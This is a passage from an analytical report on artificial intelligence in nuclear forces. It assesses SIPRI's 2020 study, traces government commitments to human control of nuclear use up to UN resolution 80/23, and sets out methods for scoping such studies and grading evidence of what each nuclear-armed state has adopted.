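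The 2020 report by Boulanin and colleagues now looks far too confident in its forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human understanding across the board. It said that even the most optimistic researchers expected AGI to stay "in the realm of science fiction for the foreseeable future". This misdescribed the optimists even in 2020. The article cited for it was about the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that a "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence, would come by 2045, when some submarines ordered in 2020 should still be in service. In July 2026 leading technologists warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", as Kimball reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, 2026). Automating research is not the same as AGI, and the technologists may be wrong about how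 close they are.

The report's warning about testing has held up better. Boulanin and colleagues thought that the lack of a reliable way to verify machine-learning systems should keep states from using them in nuclear forces, but that some states might lower their standards to stay ahead. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, January 2026) describes much the same difficulty in NC3, where training data and benchmarks are scarce. It is unknown whether any state has lowered its standards.

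Boulanin and colleagues also saw that conditions for arms control talks were deteriorating. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, New START, expired in early 2026. They deserve only modest credit for seeing this, because when they wrote, the United States had already left another nuclear treaty with Russia in 2019 and New START's original term was about to run out.

Finally, they thought it "not impossible to imagine" that states could agree to reject fully automated nuclear command and control. This has partly happened. Several governments have since promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use, but they have made no binding agreement, and all nine nuclear-armed states either voted against a UN text on the subject or abstained.

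Six statements are a small sample, and someone else might have picked others. Still, the early researchers were more accurate about politics and the weaknesses of machine learning than about how fast the technology would advance. An analyst starting early on another technology would be wise to put more effort into studying how it fails than into predicting when it will arrive.

### What the early studies missed

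Boulanin and colleagues did not anticipate that officers might soon ask a general-purpose assistant to summarise reports or draft plans. By 2025 a paper by Chernavskikh and Palayer and a UN resolution were both using a new word, "hallucination", for the false statements that language models make with apparent confidence. Geist and Lohn had come closer to anticipating this use in 2018 with their program that advises leaders on escalation, but they imagined a specialised system that had mastered wargames. A general-purpose assistant can enter a headquarters as office software, so a researcher who looks for AI only in warning systems and missiles will overlook it.

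The early studies also underrated AI companies. Boulanin and colleagues mentioned companies mainly as sources of talent and innovation that could give a country an advantage. They included industry among those who needed to understand the risks, but addressed their recommendations to states and international organisations. By 2026, Kimball listed private companies before governments when describing the competition to develop advanced AI. When Nobel laureates and nuclear experts met in Italy that July, an OpenAI employee sat on the panel about AI in nuclear weapon systems. Commercial development also weakens the procurement argument for early study, at least for staff work. That argument relies on designs lasting for decades, as they do for radars and submarines. A new warning radar takes years, but a company can offer an improved model to all its customers within days, so the argument applies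 poorly to software that an armed force buys as a service.

### From studies to commitments

In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues recommended that governments and international organisations do four things:

- make officials, industry and civil society aware of the risks;
- publish more about military AI, including how it fits into plans for nuclear forces and what limits apply;
- work together on the safety and security of AI, and on uses that benefit everyone;
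- agree on concrete limits to AI in nuclear forces.

Governments have since acted on parts of this list, which does not mean that they did so because of the list.

The best-documented path from a study to a policy starts with the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by Eric Schmidt. Its final report, in 2021, recommended restrictions on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who was then at the White House, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he proposed a similar statement in mid-2021 and that Pentagon officials found the idea weird. It got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy, "almost because they had bigger fish to fry". The United States promised to keep a "human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. McGuire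 was describing his own achievement, so his account calls for some caution, but it is specific and does not flatter the Pentagon. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House official for arms control, added that think tanks and academics had been discussing AI for a few years by then. This suggests that the early literature as a whole had some influence on opinion, but it doesn't show that any particular study did.

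Vaddi remembered Britain and France adopting versions of the American promise later in 2022. But the three governments submitted their joint working paper to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference on 29 July, before the Pentagon released the review in October. If the American wording came first, it must have circulated privately. The British and French version promises "human control and involvement" for actions critical to informing and executing such decisions, so the texts almost certainly share an origin.

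These promises cover more than the launch decision. If a program ranks the options in a leader's briefing, and the ranking counts as critical to informing the decision, a human has to be involved in that step too. But the promises don't specify which actions are critical or how much a human must do. McGuire objects to summarising the American position as "no AI in NC3", because he expects AI to be hugely useful in early warning.

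In September 2024 the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit in Seoul included human control over nuclear use in its Blueprint for Action. On 16 November Xi and Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Vaddi said Washington had worked for a couple of years to get this from Beijing, and McGuire said he and his colleagues had made seeking a Chinese commitment part of the American one. The commission's report therefore has a traceable, if indirect, connection to the Xi–Biden statement. The statement is narrower than the 2022 promises, since it covers the decision but not the work that informs it, and Vaddi would not call it an agreement. Scharre and Depp had also argued for such a statement in their 2024 article, but the only visible connection is that the article came first. The early studies likewise came before the US defence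 authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, with no other visible connection to it. In that act, Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

In October 2025, Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico submitted a draft resolution to the General Assembly on the risks of AI in nuclear command (United Nations catalogue entry, 2025). It was the Assembly's first attempt to address these risks, as Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* notes. The Assembly adopted the text on 1 December as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025). The resolution demands human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications, which is broader than any of the earlier promises. It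 also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

The resolution quotes the Chinese–American and British–French statements, so it clearly draws on them. It cites no research. Its concerns about automation bias, shorter decision times and misleading outputs match those in the academic literature, but so many people had written about them by 2025 that nobody can credit SIPRI or RAND for their inclusion.

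The Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine votes against came from nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. The United Nations lists the other three as Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The remaining nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had made a related promise three years earlier. According to Mennesson and Harjani, these three governments objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3, and China gave a similar reason for abstaining. Russia thought it premature to discuss the subject in the Assembly before the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan complained that the text ignored risks outside NC3 and differences in how states manage their systems and disclose information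 about them.

Collingridge would have expected the contrast between 2022 and 2025. McGuire got his sentence into American policy while the Pentagon thought little was at stake. By the time of the vote, governments were defending the benefits they hoped to get from AI in the same systems. Other explanations are possible, though. The United States had a new president, and a government can more easily accept a promise it words itself than a demand from 118 others. The Assembly's demand also covered more than the earlier promises.

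Progress since then has been slow. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, 2026, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*), so it produced no agreed text on AI. In June governments and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva for three days to discuss military AI, in what *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls the first such gathering under UN auspices. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. At a conference in early December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of weapons, but all nine of those states had boycotted it, according to an Associated Press report, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (WPXI, 2026).

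Of SIPRI's four recommendations, governments have done most about awareness. They have published promises about human control but little about the systems those promises cover. Joint technical work is still largely a proposal. In September 2026, Kimball suggested that the major nuclear-armed states discuss automated "firebreaks" to stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. He also noted that these states had not held sustained talks on how to put human control into practice and had not agreed on a definition of it.

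## Choosing the scope and listing where AI can enter

Governments have promised to keep the use of nuclear weapons under human control, but they have not agreed which systems the promise covers. An analyst starting a mapping study also has to decide which systems to cover. Such a study lists where a technology could enter, records what outsiders know about its adoption, and traces its possible effects. Anything the analyst leaves out at this stage cannot appear in the findings.

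### Which AI

Boulanin and colleagues limited their 2020 report to narrow AI, meaning programs that do particular tasks, and within that to machine learning and autonomy. This kept the report focused on equipment that armed forces might plausibly have bought at the time. A study that begins now also needs to include language models, as *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) does. Armed forces are interested in these models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists American contracts for decision-support tools based on them. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), developers are working on tools to help senior officials plan for scenarios and choose courses of action.

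The models that companies offer to governments are often adapted from public ones, so an analyst can learn about them by testing the public versions. Analysts have no such access to the software in a warning radar. A public model is still an imperfect substitute, since the government version may have had further training or different instructions.

The scope should cover agents, which are language models that choose and carry out the steps of a task themselves, as a separate category. An officer can read a language model's mistaken summary and doubt it, but an agent that makes the same mistake may redirect a surveillance drone before an officer sees the error. SIPRI's definition of autonomy covers agents in principle, but most of the military examples in the 2020 report were vehicles and weapons.

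It is safer to define the study's scope by what software does, such as detecting objects or recommending actions, than by whether it is called "AI". Boulanin and colleagues point out that people stop calling a technique AI once it is common. For example, air defences have used automatic target recognition, software that picks out and ranks incoming threats, since the 1970s, and a search of today's defence budgets for "AI" could easily miss it. With the older automation in scope, the analyst can use it as a baseline to see what the newer software changes.

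### Which weapons and supporting systems

The narrowest option is to study only warheads and the missiles, aircraft and submarines that carry them. Outsiders can count most of these, and treaties have defined them. But AI would change less here than elsewhere, because ballistic missiles have always steered themselves after launch. Boulanin and colleagues define nuclear weapon systems much more broadly, including command and control, early warning, and intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR).

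That definition depends on a term that China and the United States use differently. According to Su and colleagues, NC3 in China refers mainly to the software and applications in technical command systems. The American definition covers the whole infrastructure for following events, planning, deciding and directing forces. If both countries promised to keep AI out of NC3, they would be promising different things. An analyst can avoid the problem by listing functions, such as "detecting a launch" or "transmitting an order", and checking each one in each country.

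Conventional weapons are the hardest category to rule in or out of scope. Boulanin and colleagues included those with strategic effects, such as long-range precision missiles, combat aircraft and missile defences. The main reason to include them is entanglement, the sharing of equipment between nuclear and conventional forces. In their 2025 paper for SIPRI, Chernavskikh and Palayer cite American early-warning satellites, which are used to detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks and can trigger missile defences. Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads.

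The United States plans to increase the overlap. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a Pentagon strategy for connecting forces on land, at sea, in the air and elsewhere so that commanders can share data and act faster. The Pentagon intends to use AI to sort and analyse the incoming information. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. Software bought for conventional commanders could therefore end up handling information that nuclear commanders depend on.

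A workable rule is to include a conventional system if it could find, destroy, blind or intercept nuclear forces or the systems that direct them. Without a limit, the study may never end, since almost any weapon could matter to a nuclear force in some war. This rule includes a drone that follows submarines but not a self-driving supply truck. The analyst also needs a rough picture of the conventional balance between each pair of rivals, because a weaker state may plan to use nuclear weapons first if it expects to lose a conventional war.

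### Which states, and how far ahead

Boulanin and colleagues covered eight states and left out Israel because it does not declare its arsenal. Su and colleagues included it. Israel's silence means there are few official documents to cite, but it doesn't affect whether Israeli uses of AI could raise nuclear risk. A table row for Israel with many blanks is more useful than no row, because the blanks show readers what isn't known.

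The study should also cover some states without nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues argue that AI-enabled conventional and cyber weapons could let such states disrupt a nuclear-armed opponent's forces, and that nuclear-armed states have begun to mention this threat in their doctrines. Non-nuclear allies can also create risks by accident. In a scenario from SIPRI's workshops, a non-nuclear American ally loses control of a surveillance drone, which alarms Russia as an unknown object near its naval base at Murmansk.

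The choice of period affects the findings as much as the choice of states. In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues expected armed forces to need many years, perhaps decades, to turn the latest advances into working capabilities, but they set no end date. Geist and Lohn chose 2040. No single end date suits both office software and submarines, so the analyst should set separate periods for software and for major equipment. Leaving out artificial general intelligence is defensible in a study of the next two years, but in a study that runs to 2050 the analyst should at least say which conclusions would fail if such systems appeared.

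### Nuclear use only, or proliferation too

Proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to more states. SIPRI's project and most of the early literature concentrated on states that already had them. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that this focus leaves out a serious danger. A weapons programme needs skilled people, and a language model might supply some of their expertise. Companies have a commercial reason to make their general models good at science, even though they have none to build a tool for proliferators. AI can also help detect proliferation, for example by searching satellite images for hidden facilities.

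Allison and Herzog represent this contest with an index, RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t). P is a would-be proliferator's ability to escape detection at time t, and D is the ability of inspectors and intelligence agencies to detect the programme. They start P at 20 and D at 50, so the index begins at −30, with the detectors ahead. P then rises along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and more slowly as the technology matures. D rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. If the index turns positive, hiding a programme becomes more attractive.

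Allison and Herzog present the index as an aid to thought, not a forecast. That is the right way to read it, because its units don't correspond to anything that has been measured and the outcome depends on the growth rates they choose. They also cite a sceptic, Montgomery, who expects that states may struggle to build new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they did with earlier equipment. They reply that AI differs because general-purpose models are so widely available that many states will already have people who can use them.

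Whether to include proliferation depends mainly on the period the study covers. Proliferation hardly affects what happens in a crisis next year, but over thirty years a tenth or eleventh nuclear-armed state could change the risk more than any improvement in radar software. Studying it also requires evidence about inspections and exports instead of missiles and alert levels. Designers of tests for AI models can combine the subjects more easily, because they can put every question to the same models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), for example, covers escalation, proliferation, non-proliferation and arms control. For a mapping study of stability, a sensible compromise is to leave out proliferation, say so, and keep arms control verification.

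### The list of entry points

Boulanin and colleagues sorted the possible uses of AI into four groups: early warning and ISR, command and control, delivery, and non-nuclear operations. The table below splits up the last group, which ranged from missile defence to faked videos, and adds language models and verification. It lists what AI could do, whether or not any state uses it that way. Each row gives one of several benefits and one of several harms.

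| Where AI can enter | What it would do | A possible benefit | A possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning and ISR | Pick out launches, vehicles and unusual movements in sensor data | Leaders learn of a real attack sooner and have longer to decide | Operators believe a false alarm because the system is usually right |
| Command and control | Protect communications, help planners manage forces, suggest options | Orders still get through after an attack | Commanders accept a flawed option that they have no time to check |
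| Delivery | Steer missiles, gliders, drones and underwater vehicles | Leaders can recall a drone, unlike a ballistic missile | A nuclear-armed drone malfunctions while out of contact |
| Missile and air defence | Identify, track and help intercept incoming weapons | An attacker can be less sure of success | A rival fears for its ability to retaliate and builds more missiles |
| Cyber operations | Search software for flaws and networks for intruders | Defenders repair weaknesses in command networks | Attackers find the weaknesses first |
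| Physical security and maintenance | Patrol bases and predict equipment failures | Fewer break-ins and breakdowns | Staff rely on a prediction and miss a dangerous fault |
| Conventional forces | Guide precision weapons and coordinate drones | A state can defend itself without turning to nuclear weapons | A strike on shared equipment looks like an attack on nuclear forces |
| Information leaders rely on | Summarise reports and draft briefings; opponents can use it to produce fakes | Leaders see more of the relevant evidence in time | An invented or faked fact influences a decision |
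| Arms control verification | Search images, seismic signals and trade data for violations | Inspectors find cheating earlier | A wrong accusation damages a treaty |

The same property of a technology often produces both benefit and harm. Drones that can stay in the air for days could pass on launch orders if satellites failed, and both superpowers once kept signal rockets for this purpose. The same endurance could let the drones watch an opponent's mobile missiles. An analyst therefore has to list the benefits and harms for both the state that adopts the technology and its rival.

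### AI in arms control verification

Verification means checking that states are keeping an agreement. It belongs on the list partly because analysts who look only for dangers would otherwise overlook one of the clearest possible benefits. It also shares much of its equipment with the first row of the table, since a satellite that helps a state find targets can help an inspector check a declaration.

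The most developed case is nuclear test monitoring. According to Allison and Herzog, the organisation preparing to enforce the treaty that bans such tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes. It combines data on ground vibrations, underwater sound, sound too low for people to hear, and traces of radioactive material in the air. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, is applying AI to remote monitoring and inspections. Image recognition could also let researchers and smaller states search commercial satellite pictures, which used to require a major power's resources.

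Machine learning is less suited to other kinds of verification. Earthquakes and past nuclear tests have left plenty of recordings, but inspectors have few examples of secret weapons facilities, which their owners disguise. Boulanin and colleagues add that a state could plant misleading data to fool the program. The program's opacity is a particular problem because a government accused of cheating will ask for evidence, and inspectors who can only say that a program flagged a building are unlikely to convince anyone. AI is therefore more useful for choosing where to inspect than for proving a violation.

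### First-order and higher-order effects

In *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, a chapter of Boulanin's 2019 volume, Avin and Amadae (2019) classify AI's effects by where the technology enters. First-order effects come from putting it into nuclear command and control or delivery systems. Higher-order effects come from its use in the computers and among the people around the nuclear force, for example in satellites that relay images, planning simulators, or the news services that officials read. The terms describe how directly AI acts on the nuclear force, not how serious the effect is.

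Some higher-order effects come from a state's own choices. A state that adds machine-learning software to a supporting computer gives attackers a new way in, because they can alter inputs to fool the software. Other effects come from an opponent who uses AI against a nuclear force that contains none. In Avin and Amadae's example, one country searches another's trade, budget and procurement records to work out which computers the other's nuclear forces use. It might even supply parts for them. Automated tools then look for flaws in the software and disguise the attacker's traffic as normal network activity. Spies could do some form of all this during the Cold War, but AI could make it cheaper, faster and harder to trace.

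The same country could also build profiles of the politicians who vote on nuclear budgets, the officers who write escalation procedures or the students who might join the nuclear forces. It could then test messages on each group and keep the ones that changed its behaviour.

Avin and Amadae concede that it is hard to trace a path from one hacked supporting system to an unauthorised launch. Most of the details an outsider would need are secret, so their examples cannot show how likely such attacks are. But Avin and Amadae give a good reason to keep supporting systems in the study, which is that AI is more likely to enter them than the core of NC3, which officials guard closely and are reluctant to open to AI.

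Their recommendations partly follow the same distinction. They would keep machine learning and autonomy out of decision procedures, NC3 and nuclear ISR. For conventional ISR, they ask only for a thorough assessment of risks and costs, except where nuclear forces also depend on the system. They would treat those shared systems as nuclear. If the Pentagon carries out its plans for JADC2, that exception could cover a large part of American conventional surveillance.

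### What a study of the launch decision would miss

Su and colleagues note that governments' discussions of AI and nuclear weapons have centred on keeping humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A study limited to that issue would leave out most of the places listed in the table where AI can enter.

Suppose two nuclear-armed neighbours both keep AI away from the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and then fight over their border. One air force's planning software recommends bombing a relay station because it carries orders to enemy artillery. The station also carries orders to the enemy's nuclear missile units, but the software has no data on that. In the other country, a language model summarises the night's reports in one page for the president and omits that the missile units still have a working backup link. The president concludes that the country is about to lose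 its ability to retaliate, and orders a launch.

A human made the launch decision, and humans carried it out. An analyst who studied only that decision would report that AI played no part in this war, although AI influenced both the attack on the relay station and the president's understanding of that attack.

Events similar to each half of the story have happened, though AI is not known to have caused them. During the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, strikes hit military sites connected with nuclear forces while third parties spread false information. Defence-industry.eu's *SIPRI report highlights growing nuclear threat as modernisation accelerates* quotes SIPRI's Matt Korda as saying that this combination risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis.

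### Signs of a badly drawn scope

The most common sign of a scoping mistake is a conclusion wider than the evidence. A study that covers only launch procedures can support conclusions about those procedures, but it cannot show that human control has made nuclear risk low. Comparing the final page with the list of systems examined usually reveals the problem.

A definition of AI that excludes nothing is also a warning sign. If every program that follows if-then rules counts, then the superpowers were using AI in their nuclear forces by the 1960s, and finding that a state "uses AI" means very little. A one-sided list is suspect too, such as one from a company that mentions only faster warning of an attack, or one from campaigners that mentions only false alarms.

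Gaps matter less when the authors explain them. Boulanin and colleagues gave their reason for leaving out Israel, so readers can allow for the omission. Readers will find it much harder to allow for a comparison that uses "NC3" for different things in different countries, or a paragraph that mixes what drones can do today with what they might do in 2050. A scope can also go out of date. SIPRI's 2020 headings, for example, have no place for language-model assistants.

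## Documenting what nuclear-armed states have adopted

After listing the functions that AI could perform, an analyst has to find out which of them each state has handed over to it. Governments publish very little about the software in their nuclear forces. *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI background paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh (2024), described the available information as "severely limited". Analysts therefore have to piece together a record of adoption from fragmentary evidence, and they need to tell readers how weak each piece is.

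### Where to look

Boulanin and colleagues made the most systematic attempt in their 2020 report, and their footnotes are a good guide to where to find such evidence. For Pakistan, they used the defence production ministry's product catalogue and the armed forces' press releases. For the United States, they used research reports written for Congress, news of tests, and photographs of a B-52 bomber carrying a prototype hypersonic missile (one faster than five times the speed of sound). For China, they had the unveiling of a supersonic spy drone at a military parade rehearsal. For North Korea, they used university journals.

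They warned that governments may exaggerate or play down their progress on purpose. They also warned against summing up a country's military AI in a single description, because AI takes a different form in each system. A state may have excellent image recognition but primitive command software.

Where direct evidence is missing, SIPRI's 2024 paper uses armed forces' general use of AI as a clue to where they might want it in nuclear systems. This is a reasonable way to guess at intentions, but it cannot establish that a nuclear force has adopted AI, because the officials who run nuclear forces are more cautious than most software buyers.

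### SIPRI's tables

The 2020 report has one table for each of the eight states that declare their arsenals. Each row covers one kind of use, from early warning to guarding bases. The columns record whether AI is in use, an example or a mention in official sources, the project's status (research and development, production or deployed), and what is known about AI's role. In the "AI in use" column, a tick means yes and two dots mean "no or unclear".

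This layout can mislead a hasty reader. A tick means that a project involves AI, but many of the ticked projects are still in research and not in military use. The two dots can mean either that a state does not use AI for a given purpose or that nobody outside the state knows whether it does.

North Korea's table has four ticks, all for research and development. Two are based on the same 2018 article in Kim Il Sung University's journal, which Boulanin and colleagues cited in the row for early warning and ISR and again in the row for cyber operations. The article is about detecting intruders in computer networks using neural networks, a common type of machine-learning program, and genetic algorithms, which improve a solution by repeatedly combining and altering the best candidates. The third tick is based on a report that the university was studying neural networks for mobile robots, a technology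 that drones might one day use for reconnaissance. The entry for the fourth tick, command and control, lists only a "relevant working unit" in an intelligence agency, and its final column is blank.

The article on network intruders could affect nuclear risk only if North Korea's armed forces turned it into working software and installed it on networks the nuclear forces use. Boulanin and colleagues found no public evidence that North Korea had applied machine learning or autonomy in the nuclear domain. They included university papers because the North Korean state strictly controls all advanced research. State control is a fair reason to note the papers, but it is only weak evidence that they had a military purpose, since researchers under the same control also wrote programs that play the board game Go, recognise speech and translate languages.

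The American table consists of named projects, several of which the armed forces had already demonstrated in tests. These are some of the entries for the two countries:

| Kind of use | North Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing data | Article on detecting network intruders (research) | Project Maven, software that analyses surveillance video (research) |
| Reconnaissance | Study of mobile robots (research) | Perdix, a swarm of up to 100 small drones (research); Orca, a large underwater drone (production) |
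| Command and control | A "relevant working unit" (research) | Deep Green, which suggests and compares courses of action (research); management of the nuclear stockpile (research) |
| Missiles | No or unclear | Three hypersonic weapons (research; use of AI unclear) |
| Missile defence | No or unclear | Aegis missile defence (deployed) |
| Cyber operations | Signs of possible work in journals and hacking units (research) | A 2016 contest for programs that find and repair software flaws (research) |

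The full American table has thirteen entries. Only one, stockpile management, directly concerns nuclear weapons, and its final column is blank. Aegis is the only deployed system listed, and the note on its use of AI mentions only a radar seeker, which need not involve machine learning.

Counting the entries in each state's table gives a misleading ranking. Russia's table lists five deployed systems, Pakistan's lists two and the United States' lists one. Yet Boulanin and colleagues judged the United States the most advanced in adopting military AI, and Pakistan the least able of the nuclear-armed states to use the recent advances for nuclear deterrence. The counts differ from these judgements because the Russian and Pakistani tables include older kinds of automation. One of Pakistan's deployed systems is a cruise missile that navigates by comparing the ground below with a stored map, as American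 cruise missiles did in the Cold War. The rows and footnotes are still useful when read individually.

### A scale of evidence

A record is easier to use if every entry has a grade. This scale runs from the strongest evidence to the weakest:

- Fielded system: the armed forces have it, and something besides their own word confirms this, such as photographs, deliveries or an audit.
- Funded programme: a contract or a budget line shows that a government is paying for the work. Many programmes never lead to equipment. Of the new unmanned systems that Boulanin and colleagues described for the United States, only two had become official acquisition programmes by 2020.
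- Official statement: an official or a government document claims that the state uses AI for some purpose, or plans to.
- Research paper: someone in the country has studied a technique.
- Press or expert claim: a journalist or an outside analyst reports that something is happening, and other people cannot yet check the evidence.

The scale combines how far a project has progressed with how strong the evidence is. These do not always match, since a ministry may claim a deployment that does not exist and a newspaper may uncover a real one. Each entry therefore also needs the source's exact wording and date, so that someone else can revise the grade later.

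Each entry should also state whether the software uses machine learning or older automation, and how close it is to nuclear weapons. Otherwise, a program that sorts a headquarters' email would get the top grade and look more alarming than an experimental program that sorts missile warnings.

### Common errors

Analysts often mistake an announcement that a system uses AI for evidence that AI has been deployed. When Russia unveiled its modernised Tu-22M3M bomber in 2018, the commander of long-range aviation said that the plane "has artificial intelligence". Boulanin and colleagues could not establish whether the plane had AI or what the AI was for.

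American statements need the same care. Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* reports that in August 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told an intelligence conference that AI was already present in conflict. He was talking about war in general, including opponents' cyberattacks and faked media, but the remark could easily end up in an article about American nuclear forces. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports that at his command's annual symposium Correll listed the integration of AI alongside the modernisation of NC3, which does not show that AI is part of that modernisation.

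A government's silence about military AI also doesn't prove that it has no projects. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review referred to AI only indirectly, in a brief mention of Russia's autonomous nuclear-armed underwater drone, although the Pentagon was then working on many of the projects in SIPRI's table. In India, a task force gave the defence minister a report on military AI in 2018, and two years later the government had still not published it in full. A good record has separate entries for "the government denies it", "we looked and found nothing" and "nobody has looked". SIPRI's two dots could mean any of these.

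Relying on English sources causes errors that are harder to notice. Without Korean-language sources, North Korea's table would be almost empty. Every weapon, sensor and command system named in China's table comes from an English-language source, in a few cases a reference website of uncertain quality. The only Chinese document the table cites is the government's 2017 plan for AI, which supports the rows on cyber operations and physical security. The surrounding chapter uses many Chinese sources, so the researchers could read them. The rows on weapons probably reflect what foreign reporters and analysts had noticed.

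Finally, people count old automation as new AI. SIPRI's 2024 paper separates machine learning from rule-based AI, in which developers write the rules. Warning systems have long used rule-based software to recognise a launch, work out the missile's path and pass the result to people for checking. Other rule-based programs help send launch orders and retarget missiles quickly. A record that lists all of these as "AI" without dates will make adoption that took place in the Cold War look like a recent surge. Perimetr, the Soviet system for guaranteeing retaliation, belongs under older automation unless better evidence of machine learning appears.

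### The American record in late 2026

The public record is fullest for the United States, which publishes more than the other nuclear-armed states. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, describes American early warning as semi-automated. Machines detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the output. This system is already in use, but it could work as described without machine learning.

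Machine learning may come to be used for the same work. In 2024, according to Agahi, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that assesses whether an object is likely to be a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. The software is meant to reduce false tracks. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, announced plans for software that would combine data from satellites, radars and other sources and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi cites the trade publication Defense News for both. The first counts as a funded programme and the second, so far, as an official statement.

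The strongest claim about command and control came in March 2026, when the head of Strategic Command said AI was "now integral" to the command's mission. This official statement was about interpreting data and did not identify any system. A June 2026 review by Paul Scharre and Michael Depp in War on the Rocks is a useful check on the claim because it ranked nuclear uses low among the Pentagon's priorities. Their mention of AI in NC3 cybersecurity counts as an expert claim because they are outside analysts, although they have followed the subject for years. They also reported that the Pentagon had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran, which is much better evidence about conventional forces than about nuclear ones.

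Other American entries are plans. The Pentagon's strategy for connecting all its forces, JADC2, includes the integration of NC3. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that in 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide investment in the allied version of this strategy and measure its progress. Since the Pentagon apparently still needed a way to measure progress, outsiders have little basis for assuming that it has made much. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers expect AI to have a key role in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence.

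Press reports can sound much more definite. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published in June 2026, claims that the AI used in the war with Iran "is now coming to the nuclear arsenal". Daniel Boguslaw, who wrote the article, drew on government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements. He is most concerned about "left of launch" operations, which use sabotage, cyberattacks or air strikes to stop an opponent's missiles before they leave the ground. His claim should be recorded as a press claim. The next step is to find the contracts behind it and, if they support it, record each one as a funded programme.

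### The other eight states

SIPRI's 2024 paper cites a report that developers are working on AI control for Russia's S-500, which shoots down aircraft and missiles. Boulanin and colleagues found in 2020 that the Russian armed forces expected AI to help them recognise objects in satellite images and analyse data from warning radars and satellites. The researchers inferred that machine learning was still separate from strategic command and the delivery of nuclear weapons.

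China's government announced research on AI for intelligence analysis and cyber-defence in its plans from 2017 onwards. SIPRI's table also lists a Chinese command system as in production. The system's designers had reportedly studied Deep Green, the American program for comparing courses of action. The source for this is an English-language chapter in a white paper published by the Pentagon, so it is an expert's claim about a rival of the United States.

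Britain and France objected that the 2025 UN resolution overlooked AI's potential benefits for NC3. This suggests that both governments may want those benefits, but it does not prove that either has adopted AI in NC3.

India planned to launch 50 surveillance satellites equipped with AI and was looking into machine learning for radar, according to SIPRI's 2024 paper. Pakistan's armed forces announced a command system for all their strategic weapons in 2012 and described it as fully automated. Boulanin and colleagues could not tell what the automation did, and found no mention of AI in official Pakistani reports on military equipment.

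The 2020 tables left out Israel, but SIPRI's 2024 paper notes the country's interest in military AI and its use of machine learning in the war in Gaza. This evidence concerns conventional forces. An official statement about AI in Israel's nuclear forces is almost impossible, because the government would have to admit that it has them.

| State | What is on record | Grade | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
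| United States | Semi-automated detection and tracking of launches | Fielded system, not necessarily machine learning | 2026 |
| United States | Machine learning to reduce false missile tracks | Funded programme | 2024 |
| United States | Data analysis at Strategic Command | Official statement | 2026 |
| United States | AI in the cybersecurity of NC3 | Expert claim | 2026 |
| Russia | Perimetr in operation | Official statement, older automation | 2011 |
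| Russia | AI control for the S-500 | Press claim | 2024 |
| China | AI for intelligence analysis and cyber-defence | Official statement of plans | 2017 |
| China | Command system influenced by Deep Green | Expert claim | 2018 |
| United Kingdom | Interest in AI's benefits for NC3 | Official statement, no adoption shown | 2025 |
| France | Interest in AI's benefits for NC3 | Official statement, no adoption shown | 2025 |
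| India | 50 surveillance satellites with AI | Press report of official plans | 2023 |
| Pakistan | Automated command system for strategic weapons | Official statement, probably older automation | 2012 |
| North Korea | Detection of network intruders | Research paper | 2018 |
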